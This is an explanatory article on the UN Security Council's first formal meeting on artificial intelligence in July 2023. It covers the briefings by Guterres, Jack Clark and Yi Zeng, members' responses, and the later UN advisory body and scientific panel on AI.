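# The UN Security Council's first meeting on artificial intelligence, 18 July 2023

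## How the Security Council came to discuss AI in July 2023

On 18 July 2023 the United Nations Security Council held its first formal meeting devoted to artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting under the title "Artificial intelligence: opportunities and risks for international peace and security". Three people briefed the Council: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic; and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All fifteen Council members then spoke, but they adopted no resolution or statement. The official verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), includes every speech, some in translation.

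### The Council and its meetings

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and any one of them can veto a resolution. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. In July 2023 they were Albania, Brazil, Ecuador, Gabon, Ghana, Japan, Malta, Mozambique, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

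The presidency rotates monthly among the members in English alphabetical order, so a state's turn comes roughly every fifteen months. The president draws up the month's programme, chairs the meetings, proposes outside speakers and may circulate a concept note, a short paper that frames a discussion. Much of the calendar is fixed in advance, and in July 2023 the Council had to deal with cross-border aid to Syria, sanctions on the Central African Republic and the UN mission in Haiti. Britain, as president, scheduled the subjects it cared about around these obligations, and its ambassador, Barbara Woodward, listed them for reporters on 3 July. The UN's summary, *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July* (2023), lists high-level meetings on sexual violence in conflict on 14 July, Ukraine on 17 July and AI on 18 July.

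A president can put a subject before the Council but cannot make its members agree about it. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, and it can bind every UN member state. In 2005, for instance, the Council used a resolution to refer the atrocities in Darfur to the International Criminal Court. A formal briefing requires much less of the members. They meet in the Council Chamber under an agenda they have adopted, hear invited speakers, and reply. The UN publishes a verbatim record, and the Council need not take any further action.

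An "Arria-formula" meeting, named after Diego Arria, a Venezuelan ambassador of the early 1990s, is less formal than a briefing. Council members organise these sessions themselves, often with states outside the Council, and the UN keeps no official record of them. *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023), an article on PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, explains that a single permanent member can stop the UN from streaming an Arria session. Britain did this in April 2023, when Russia invited an official wanted by the International Criminal Court to speak at a session about Ukrainian children. The session was streamed on YouTube instead and is missing from the UN's archives.

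### Why governments were alarmed

By the summer of 2023, the public had gained access to generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code. Developers train these systems on very large amounts of data, and the systems then generate material in response to what a user types. Earlier AI systems mostly did one job each, such as sorting images, but the new ones could do many. ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, reached 100 million users in two months, as Guterres told the Council.

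In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that government intervention would be critical, and he proposed an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. In June Guterres called the alarm bells over AI "deafening" and said they were loudest from its developers. He said that scientists and experts had declared AI a threat to humanity comparable to nuclear war. VOA's *UN to Hold First Meeting on Potential AI Threats to Global Peace* (2023) also noted that on 14 June European Union lawmakers had approved a comprehensive set of draft rules, a major step towards the first law of its kind. The gravest of these warnings were forecasts about systems that nobody had yet built, which made them an odd subject for the Council, since it usually deals with wars and crises already under way.

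### The British campaign

The Council meeting was part of a push on AI that the British government had begun in the spring. On 29 March it published a white paper (a statement of intended policy) on regulating AI. The white paper set out five principles, as listed by PassBlue: AI should be safe and secure, its workings should be explainable, it should treat people fairly, someone should be accountable for it, and people should be able to challenge its decisions and obtain redress. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly gave the Council a different list of four principles in July. The government's approach was to apply each industry's existing regulations to its use of AI.

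On 7 June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety later that year. The government also set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to do safety research before the summit. (Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT.) July was the only month before the summit when Britain would hold the Council's presidency.

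James Kariuki, Woodward's deputy, explained the plan to PassBlue on 27 June in an interview that was mostly about Ukraine. He said Britain wanted "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI" and on how international cooperation could promote its safe and responsible use. The Council would hear from the Secretary-General and two AI experts. Nothing Kariuki said in the interview amounted to a call for a global overseer, although the article's headline referred to "global oversight".

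Britain had commercial and diplomatic ambitions as well as concerns about safety. The government's press release for the day, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation* (2023), moved quickly from shared risk to the size of the British AI sector, which it put at £3.7 billion in value added and more than 50,000 jobs. Massoud (2023), in *UK's Cleverly says nations must work together on AI governance*, reported that Britain was seeking a global leadership role in putting guardrails on AI. These ambitions help explain why Britain wanted a visible, minister-led event in the Council Chamber when quieter formats were available, though they don't make its concern about safety insincere.

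### The concept note

Woodward sent Guterres the concept note four days before the meeting, in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023). The UN's published version is dated 17 July.

The note's section on opportunities is its more concrete half. Britain suggested that AI could improve early warning of conflict, flag ceasefire breaches in real time and make mine clearance more accurate. Mediators could use it to consult large groups of people at once in their own dialects, which the UN was already exploring. The note names one existing project, Project Jetson, with which the UN refugee agency tries to forecast where people will be forced to flee so that help can reach them sooner. The note also mentions monitoring sanctions and weapons proliferation and, for development more generally, drug discovery, weather prediction, fraud detection and personalised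 teaching.

The section on risks opens with a warning, attributed to "many leading experts", that more general AI technologies, "as yet undeveloped", could endanger humanity. The note does not explain how. It then turns to "AI frontier risks", meaning risks from the new capabilities that the latest advances had made possible. Those it lists are mostly things that people might do with AI: the overlap of AI with biosecurity, the misuse of advanced systems for cyberattacks, disinformation and its effect on democracy, and the design of weapons of mass destruction.

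The concept note discusses disinformation more fully than any other risk, and gives a figure only for that one. In a 2022 survey, nearly half of UN peacekeepers said that false information severely affected their missions and threatened their safety. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so the survey is better evidence that peacekeepers already had a disinformation problem than that generative AI had made it worse. When reporters asked Woodward on 3 July about the dangers of AI, she named unregulated autonomous weapons and AI in control of nuclear weapons. The note covers military AI in one general paragraph and mentions neither, although both came up repeatedly in the Chamber.

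Britain claimed that the Council had "a role to play in considering how new technologies intersect with its mandate". In practice, members could champion the use of AI for peace, give outside experts a platform, affirm the value of international cooperation, and take account of AI in "relevant mandates and resolutions". Only the last of these involves the Council's real powers. It would have the Council address AI in decisions about particular conflicts and missions, but Britain did not suggest a resolution on AI itself. Russia objected even to this cautious claim, and its delegate complained that the note contained no concrete argument tying AI to peace and security.

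The note closes with three questions for members, which in substance were these:

- How can Council members promote the safe and responsible development of AI for the sake of peace and security, while seizing its benefits for sustainable development?
- How can AI improve the UN's own tools for peace and security, and what protection may UN peace operations need against its effects?
- How can the Council better monitor and prevent the risk that AI makes conflicts and instability worse?

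The third comes closest to the Council's core job, and it is also the hardest to answer from a prepared speech.

### The change of briefers

On 2 July, Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, published a forecast titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It named Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the Chinese investment firm Sinovation Ventures, as the expected briefers. By 14 July the concept note named Clark and Zeng instead. The organisation's preview on the eve of the meeting, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), listed the new names without comment. In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, Clark (2023) called the invitation "a huge honor" but did not explain how it came about. It is not known whether Hassabis and Lee declined, had other commitments or were never confirmed.

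The new pair, like the earlier one, consisted of one person from a leading Western AI developer and one prominent figure from China. But Hassabis and Lee both ran businesses, whereas Zeng was an academic at a state research institution, so the Council heard one company's view when it might have heard two. The British government's press release described Zeng as co-director of a China-UK research centre on AI ethics and governance.

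### In what sense the meeting was a first

Woodward told reporters that Britain would be bringing AI to the Council "for the very first time" (UNifeed, *UN / UK PRESSER*, 2023). But China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, reminded the Council that China had hosted an Arria-formula meeting in 2021, "bringing emerging technologies such as AI to the Council's attention for the first time".

The earlier meeting was planned as a virtual session on 17 May 2021, during China's presidency, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021). China organised it with Kenya and Mexico, in cooperation with Egypt, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The four categories of technology on the agenda were AI, digital technology, biotechnology and new materials. The listed speakers were two senior UN officials and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International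 Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which later confirmed that he had briefed the meeting.

Roberts published an account, *The UN Security Council Tackles Emerging Technologies*, the following week. She wrote that Russia did not attend and that no resolution or agreed path forward would follow. States disagreed over whether only governments should have a say in the rules or companies and civil society should too, an argument the Council would hear again in 2023. They agreed that the Council would have to return to the subject.

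The Council had also held formal meetings on neighbouring topics, and AI came up in some of them: cybersecurity in June 2021, technology in peacekeeping that August, and technology and security in May 2022. Woodward's phrase was therefore too broad, and Zhang's claim holds only for an informal session that covered AI alongside three other fields. Security Council Report described the July 2023 meeting more precisely, as the first formal Council meeting "focused exclusively on AI". Britain placed it under "Maintenance of international peace and security", a standing agenda item broad enough to cover almost anything, so AI did not become an agenda item of its own.

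### The session

The meeting ran from 10.05 a.m. to 12.15 p.m. The British government had advertised a session of an hour and a half, so it overran by about forty-five minutes. Clark and Zeng spoke by video. A photograph with ClickOrlando's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023) shows Clark on a screen in the Chamber, and Zeng was on the screens too, according to the caption to UN Photo's *Security Council Meets on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

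Guterres spoke first, then Clark, then Zeng. Cleverly, who was in the chair, next gave Britain's national statement and called on the other members, ministers before diplomats. The full order was:

| Order | Member | Seat | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United Kingdom | Permanent | James Cleverly, Foreign Secretary |
| 2 | Japan | Elected | Takei, State Minister for Foreign Affairs |
| 3 | Mozambique | Elected | Gonçalves, Deputy Minister for Foreign Affairs |
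| 4 | United Arab Emirates | Elected | Sharaf, Assistant Minister for Advanced Science and Technology |
| 5 | China | Permanent | Zhang Jun, diplomat |
| 6 | United States | Permanent | DeLaurentis, diplomat |
| 7 | Brazil | Elected | França Danese, diplomat |
| 8 | Switzerland | Elected | Baeriswyl, diplomat |
| 9 | Ghana | Elected | Agyeman, diplomat |
| 10 | France | Permanent | De Rivière, diplomat |
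| 11 | Ecuador | Elected | Pérez Loose, diplomat |
| 12 | Malta | Elected | Frazier, diplomat |
| 13 | Gabon | Elected | Ngyema Ndong, diplomat |
| 14 | Albania | Elected | Hoxha, diplomat |
| 15 | Russia | Permanent | Polyanskiy, diplomat |

Britain had billed the session as a high-level event, but only three other governments sent anyone of ministerial rank. The other permanent members, China, France, Russia and the United States, were represented by their diplomats at the UN. Woodward had taken over from Cleverly as chair by the time Albania spoke, second to last.

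Security Council Report wrote in its forecast of 2 July that no outcome was anticipated. A negotiated text would have had poor prospects. The organisation expected members to disagree over whether the Council was the right forum, and Cleverly was due to chair a meeting on Russia's war in Ukraine the day before the AI meeting. Because the meeting was a briefing without a text, Russia had nothing to veto, and the Council adopted only its agenda that morning.

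## Guterres's proposal for a new UN body on AI

Guterres made the largest proposal of the morning. He welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity to help govern AI and named three existing organisations as models for it. He didn't identify those states, and none of the fifteen Council members took up their calls.

### The case he made

Guterres began with AI's reach, saying that generative AI had "shocked and impressed" him. He noted that printed books took more than fifty years to spread across Europe, whereas ChatGPT found a mass audience in two months. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because printing required new presses and literate readers, while OpenAI launched a website to a public that was already online. He cited finance industry estimates that AI could contribute $10 trillion to $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030. He also expected AI to affect all three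 pillars of the UN's work: peace and security, development, and human rights. He said it could help with medical research and education, but that the UN's human rights chief had seen evidence that it can amplify bias and enable new levels of authoritarian surveillance.

Guterres then warned that terrorists, criminals and states could use AI to kill and destroy on a vast scale, and that the technical and financial barriers were low. He said AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations, but gave no examples. Generative AI could make disinformation and hate speech much worse. Systems could also malfunction or have unforeseen effects, and he pointed to social media, which people built to connect with one another and now use to incite hatred. He found the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons, biotechnology, neurotechnology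 and robotics "deeply alarming". Guterres didn't rank these dangers, and they need different remedies. For example, an agency that could spot a dangerous model before its release would do little about deepfakes that people make with models already on the market.

The best part of the briefing was his explanation of why AI would be hard to govern. He gave three reasons:

- The public already had wide access to powerful models.
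- AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, can move around the world "leaving very little trace".
- Private companies lead the field to a degree that has few parallels in other strategic technologies.

The role of companies is a particular problem for the UN because treaties bind states. A government that signs one must still pass laws and enforce them on its own firms, and Guterres said governments had a "huge skills gap" on AI.

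Guterres then listed four "entry points" that already existed. States had agreed guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2018 and 2019 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had produced a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The UN's counter-terrorism office and its crime research institute had advised governments on terrorist use of AI. The International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, hosted the "AI for Good" summits. None of these creates a legal duty. As The OWP noted in the 2023 commentary *Secretary General Proposes New UN Agency To Mitigate AI Risks*, UNESCO's text covers eleven policy areas but leaves out armed conflict.

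Guterres argued that AI needs global standards, and that this made the UN "the ideal place" to set them. He added that the UN Charter's emphasis on protecting succeeding generations gave the organisation "a clear mandate" to deal with long-term global risks. That phrase in the Charter refers to war, so applying it to AI in general requires a broad reading. The argument from global standards is better, but it only shows that a body with worldwide membership would have more legitimacy than a group of rich states. It doesn't show whether the UN could act quickly enough or hire the people it would need.

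### Inspection, standards and science

Guterres wanted the proposed entity to help countries get the most from AI, reduce existing and potential risks, and "establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". It would also gather expertise for governments that lacked it and support joint research on AI tools for development. A modest advisory office could do much of this, but monitoring and governance would require authority, so his choice of existing organizations as models matters most for those two functions.

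Guterres's models for the new body were the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The UN Security Council's verbatim record joins the three with "and", which suggests a body with something of each. The version his office posted, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023), uses "or", which makes them alternatives. The three organizations do very different jobs, and Guterres didn't explain what he would borrow from any of them.

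Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA inspect it. Inspectors visit the sites, measure the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. If their findings don't match what the state declared, the agency's board can report the state to the Security Council. An equivalent for AI might require developers to declare their most powerful systems, and send inspectors to test them and confirm that nobody was building others in secret.

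Guterres had already supplied the main objection to this when he said that AI tools leave "very little trace". Nuclear inspection works because uranium and plutonium are scarce, physical and measurable, and a bomb needs a known minimum of them. A trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy in hours while the original stays in place. Inspectors would have no stock to count, and could find everything in order at one site without learning anything about copies elsewhere.

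A defender of the analogy could answer that the inspectors should look at hardware. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips in big data centres, which are hard to hide and concentrated in a few places. *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes UN-appointed scientists who found that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China 15%. The analogy therefore partly holds, because inspectors could watch for new large-scale training, although they could do nothing about models already in circulation. This concentration makes inspection more practical but also politically difficult, because an AI inspectorate would have to begin with two of the Council's five permanent members. Those five are also the recognised nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation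 Treaty, which leaves them to accept inspections voluntarily.

Member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) agree standards on matters such as pilot licensing and the airworthiness of aircraft, then write them into national law and enforce them. A state that departs from a standard is supposed to notify ICAO, which also audits how well governments supervise safety. ICAO does not license airlines or ground planes. In an AI body modelled on ICAO, member states would agree, for example, which tests a model must pass before release, and national regulators would apply them.

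The aviation model fits an industry of private companies much better than nuclear inspection does, since airlines and aircraft makers are mostly companies too. But aviation standards are easier to enforce than AI standards would be. A plane has to land, and a country can turn away airlines from states with poor safety oversight, so governments have a strong reason to meet the common standard. An AI model can reach users abroad over the internet without anyone's permission. Governments could still bar a company from selling in their markets, which would matter to a large firm, but that would not stop people from using a model that anyone can download and run. Aviation rules also draw on decades of accident investigations, while in 2023 there was no agreed way to test an advanced AI system for safety.

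At the IPCC, scientists review the published work on climate change and summarise what is known and how certain it is, and governments approve the summaries. The IPCC does no research of its own and can't order anyone to cut emissions. An AI version would give every government, including those with no AI experts, the same account of what the technology can do and what its dangers are. This is the easiest of the three models to copy, because it needs neither inspectors nor a treaty, and it would hardly matter that AI tools are untraceable. But it would also do the least, since it could close some of the skills gap but could not "administer" any mechanism of governance. It would also have trouble getting evidence, because AI companies hold much of the relevant knowledge and decide for themselves what to publish.

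Although Guterres did not propose it, bodies modelled on the three organisations he cited could in principle work in sequence. A scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would establish the risks, a standards body like the International Civil Aviation Organization would turn the panel's findings into rules, and inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance.

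### The interim steps

In the meantime Guterres promised an advisory board and previewed his New Agenda for Peace, a policy brief on peace and security. It would make three recommendations to member states on AI governance:

1. Develop national strategies for the responsible design, development and use of AI, consistent with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law.
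2. Join a multilateral process to develop norms, rules and principles for military uses of AI, with other interested groups taking part.
3. Agree on a global framework to regulate data-driven technology, including AI, when governments use it for counter-terrorism, and to strengthen oversight of it.

The brief would also call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Guterres separately urged states to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

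None of the three recommendations asked states to create the new entity. They are sensible, and the third is the most pointed because it concerns what governments do with AI. But national strategies would vary by state, and the other two recommendations would begin with negotiations of no fixed length. Guterres launched the brief on 20 July, two days after the Council meeting, in a speech the UN published as *Launching New Agenda for Peace Policy Brief* (Guterres, 2023). In the brief, also issued by the UN in his name, he wrote that the benefits of new technologies "cannot come at the expense of global security".

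The advisory board was the only step Guterres could take by himself. He said it would bring together people from different sectors and report on options for global AI governance by the end of 2023.

### The response in the Chamber

China was polite but noncommittal. Zhang Jun said that many of the Secretary-General's proposals "deserve our study", and he supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN in developing principles for AI. He also said his government wanted an international mechanism open to every country, a description that could fit either an agency or a conference.

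Russia was the only member to reject the idea outright. "We are opposed to establishing supranational oversight bodies for AI," Polyanskiy said, as part of a broader argument about sovereignty. Strictly speaking, only an inspectorate with authority over states would be supranational. Russia's objection did not rule out bodies modelled on ICAO, which leaves enforcement to governments, or the IPCC, which has no enforcement role.

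Most of the other Council members wanted the UN involved but did not call for a new body. Brazil called the UN the only organisation capable of the global coordination needed "to oversee and shape" AI. France said it offered "an irreplaceable framework", and Japan valued its ability to bring people together. Ghana, Ecuador and France praised the New Agenda for Peace. The United Arab Emirates wanted common rules "before it is too late" but warned against making them too rigid. Britain named several existing organisations it wanted to work with, from UNESCO to the G7, but no new one. The United States described voluntary guidelines at home and welcomed further discussion.

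Four elected members made more substantive proposals. Malta wanted a global agreement on common standards. Ecuador called for a legally binding international framework. Gabon asked the UN to develop a regulatory framework "with appropriate control mechanisms". Mozambique said that states should negotiate a treaty to "govern and monitor" AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. Mozambique's proposal came closest to an argument for an agency, since such a treaty would presumably need a body to do the monitoring, but it depended on evidence that nobody had yet produced.

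Delegates' silence on the proposed entity is weak evidence of opposition, since they mostly read from prepared statements and few governments would commit to a new international organisation on the spot. Still, Guterres had no visible sponsor on the Council. According to The OWP, the Simon Institute, a think tank that lobbies the UN, advised that same month against "rushed proposals for new institutions".

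### From an agency to an advisory report

Guterres convened the group as the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, for twelve months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' web page for the group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. They served as individuals, not as government representatives. They published an interim report in December 2023, meeting Guterres's deadline, and the final report, with seven recommendations, on 19 September 2024, according to a United Nations press release (2024).

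*Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, supported part of Guterres's case. It found that governments, companies and international organisations had already written hundreds of guides and sets of principles on AI, but that none was truly global and whole parts of the world had no voice in the discussions. Its proposals included an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on AI standards, help for countries that lacked AI skills and infrastructure, a global fund and an AI office within the UN.

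The advisory body proposed a much more limited role for the UN in setting standards than that of ICAO, whose members adopt standards through the organisation itself. It wanted the UN to bring together the organisations that already write technical standards, such as ITU and the International Organization for Standardization, and help them make their work compatible. In the final report, the members wrote that they did "not presently propose" any UN role beyond a forum for discussing and agreeing on standards. They added that if formal safety standards did emerge, "an eventual agency" might use them to monitor AI and check that developers complied.

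So the advisory body postponed the inspectorate without rejecting it. Setting standards before sending inspectors is sound, because inspectors can't verify compliance with rules that don't exist. The risk in waiting is that the standards never become formal and the agency is never created.

Days later, on 22 September 2024, governments at the Summit of the Future adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a broader declaration called the Pact for the Future. In the compact, they acted on two of the proposals by deciding to set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres had told the Council fourteen months earlier that the summit would be "an ideal opportunity" for decisions on AI.

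### The panel and the Dialogue

Diplomats took most of another year to settle the details. The UN General Assembly adopted them on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to its voting summary.

Under the resolution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest. Their main task is to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year that synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They can also write shorter briefs on particular themes. Up to twice a year, their co-chairs update the General Assembly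 and hear its views. The resolution gives them no right to test a model, enter a data centre or demand information from a company.

The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York and held alongside existing conferences there. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups compare their approaches and hear the panel's report. Two co-chairs then write a summary, which no one is required to accept. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, which is the closest the resolution comes to making international norms. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the Dialogue is "not a regulatory or enforcement body" and that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

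The Secretary-General must support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", supplemented by voluntary contributions. The General Assembly may reconsider the bodies' terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

The resolution's tightest restriction confines both the panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain". Negotiators made this limit explicit in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Guterres had told the Council that both military and non-military AI could have very serious consequences for peace. The panel can still examine civilian AI that criminals use for cyberattacks, for example, but it may not assess AI in weapons or military command. Guterres nevertheless put peace and security first among the things that AI would shape when he addressed the panel's first meeting, according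 to *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The UN copied only one of Guterres's three models, the IPCC, and did so with important changes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) includes a comparison of the two panels by Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each cycle of reports, while the AI panel must report every year. Governments help set the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, but no such assembly of states oversees the AI panel. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its experts, but richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government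 influence.

An annual report suits a technology that changes this fast, and scientists who need no government's approval can speak more frankly. But governments can't easily disown a climate summary they have approved line by line, and no government is tied to the AI panel's findings in that way. The panel also isn't fully independent of companies. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms.

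The resolution reflects little of the other two models, ICAO and the IAEA. The Dialogue's agenda includes the compatibility of different countries' rules, which ICAO also works on, but the Dialogue can't adopt a standard. Nothing in the resolution resembles the IAEA.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel's 40 places. The General Assembly approved Guterres's list in February 2026 by an overwhelming vote, "with the United States strongly objecting", according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The members' term runs until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. In March they elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, and since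 it objected even to a panel that writes reports, it is very unlikely to admit UN inspectors to its data centres.

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Dialogue, scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. The report's central warning was that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) also describes a dilemma for governments, because good rules depend on scientific evidence that may become clear only after the time for acting has passed. This is a problem for Mozambique's 2023 position that a treaty should wait for credible evidence of an existential risk. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause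 catastrophic harm. A fuller assessment is due in 2027.

An inspectorate would have to evaluate AI systems. The panel's members also wrote, in a passage quoted by The Indian Express, that methods for doing this were underdeveloped and that the institutions needed for independent assessments of capability and risk "remain embryonic".

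## Jack Clark's proposal that governments test AI systems

Clark, who spoke straight after Guterres, argued that governments first had to learn how to test AI. He left aside the question of which institution should govern it. Any of the bodies Guterres had in mind would need to know what an AI system can do and how it can fail, and Clark told the Council that there was no agreed way to find out.

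### Clark and his company

Clark had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, whose chatbot, Claude, competed with ChatGPT. Anthropic opened a new version of Claude to the public on 11 July 2023, a week before the meeting. The company was valued at $4.1 billion, according to Mammoth Times' *Anthropic — the $4.1 billion OpenAI rival — debuts new A.I. chatbot* (2023), and had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023, according to Fortune. It had raised $450 million that spring and listed Google among the investors. It reportedly hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years for a model as much as ten times as powerful as Claude 2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says the Only Way to Stop Bad AI*. Roose spent several weeks at the company and, in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (2023), described a nervous start-up trying to beat ChatGPT and prevent an AI apocalypse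 at the same time.

Clark's warning to the Council about a small group of powerful companies covered his own company, Anthropic. He was open about this, and named Claude alongside ChatGPT and Google's Bard as products of "corporate interests". He didn't mention that Anthropic was already lobbying in Washington for the kind of testing he recommended. VentureBeat reported that earlier in 2023 Anthropic had asked Congress for $15 million for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that develops technical standards. In June it had sent the US government a set of proposed rules.

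The idea predated the lobbying campaign but not Clark's job. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should track AI as they track inflation or road traffic, and predicted that companies would otherwise pay for measurement schemes that suited their own commercial interests.

### The argument

Clark began by saying that private companies had the computers, data and capital to build advanced AI, so they would probably go on deciding how it developed. He thought this would bring huge benefits but also threaten peace, because people could misuse the systems (one that helps with biology might also help make biological weapons) and because the systems were unpredictable.

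Clark's best image for the unpredictability of AI was "It is as though we are building engines without understanding the science of combustion." Users find abilities in an AI system that its developers never anticipated, and faults may not appear until after release. In the prepared text he posted online, Clark wrote that "we do not fully understand these systems". The UN Security Council's record leaves out "fully", which makes the claim too strong, since developers know a good deal about how they train a model even when they can't explain a particular answer. Although Clark didn't mention it, the history of engines also supports his case for testing. Engineers built working steam engines long before physicists had a theory of heat, and governments responded to exploding boilers with inspections and pressure tests, which didn't require a complete theory either.

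Clark asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of human labour, traded "at the speed of a computer" and getting cheaper and more capable over time. He said that companies were producing this labour, and that whoever sells a substitute for human workers gains political influence. He used the same analogy to argue that societies should examine AI, as they examine people before letting them do critical jobs in the emergency services or the military.

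The analogy shows why AI matters to people who will never use a chatbot, and it raises the right question about who profits. It is less useful as a guide to testing. An exam for paramedics can be short because examiners already know a lot about people, such as that a candidate who can calculate a drug dose can almost certainly also recognise a patient. An AI system may do the harder task and fail the easier one. It also can't answer for its mistakes as a paramedic does, so responsibility has to fall on the company that made it or the organisation that used it. But testing before release is more valuable for AI than for people, which supports Clark's proposal, because a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy, while a paramedic's bad habit is limited to one person.

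Finally, Clark said there were no standards, or "even best practices", for testing frontier systems (the most advanced ones) for discrimination, misuse or safety. Without them, he said, governments could not write rules that held developers to account, and companies kept an "information advantage". He concluded that any sensible regulation would start with the ability to evaluate a system, and any failed approach with "grand policy ideas" that nobody could back with measurements.

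His claim about standards was fair, if a little sweeping. Researchers already had public datasets for detecting bias in language and image systems, and Whittlestone and Clark had listed several of them. But there was no agreement on which tests to run on a general-purpose model, or on what would count as a good result.

### From Atari to fighter jets

To show how fast AI was advancing, Clark told the Council that ten years earlier DeepMind had taught a system to play old computer games, and that systems built with "the same techniques" could now beat military pilots in simulations, stabilise the plasma in fusion reactors and design parts of computer chips. If techniques for playing games could be applied to simulated air combat within a decade, governments would be unwise to wait for a dangerous use before building the capacity to test AI systems.

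The game research is Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error from a score. DeepMind's program received the pixels on the screen, the changes in the score and a list of possible joystick moves, but no rules. A neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers, estimated how many points each move would eventually bring. Its estimates were supposed to satisfy this equation, averaged over whatever might happen next:

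Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of making move *a* in situation *s*. It equals the immediate reward *r* plus the value of the best move *a′* in the next situation *s′*, multiplied by γ, a number below one that makes later points count for less. When the two sides of the equation differed, the program adjusted the network to narrow the gap. It also stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them, so that recent play didn't dominate what it learned. With the same design and settings for seven games, it beat earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. Some other Atari games stayed difficult for years. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across a set of 57 games to 2020, when a system added a program to manage the learning.

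The air combat example comes from a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In August 2020, an AI pilot from Heron Systems beat an F-16 pilot in five straight simulated dogfights (DARPA, 2020). Heron had trained it by deep reinforcement learning on at least four billion examples, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*.

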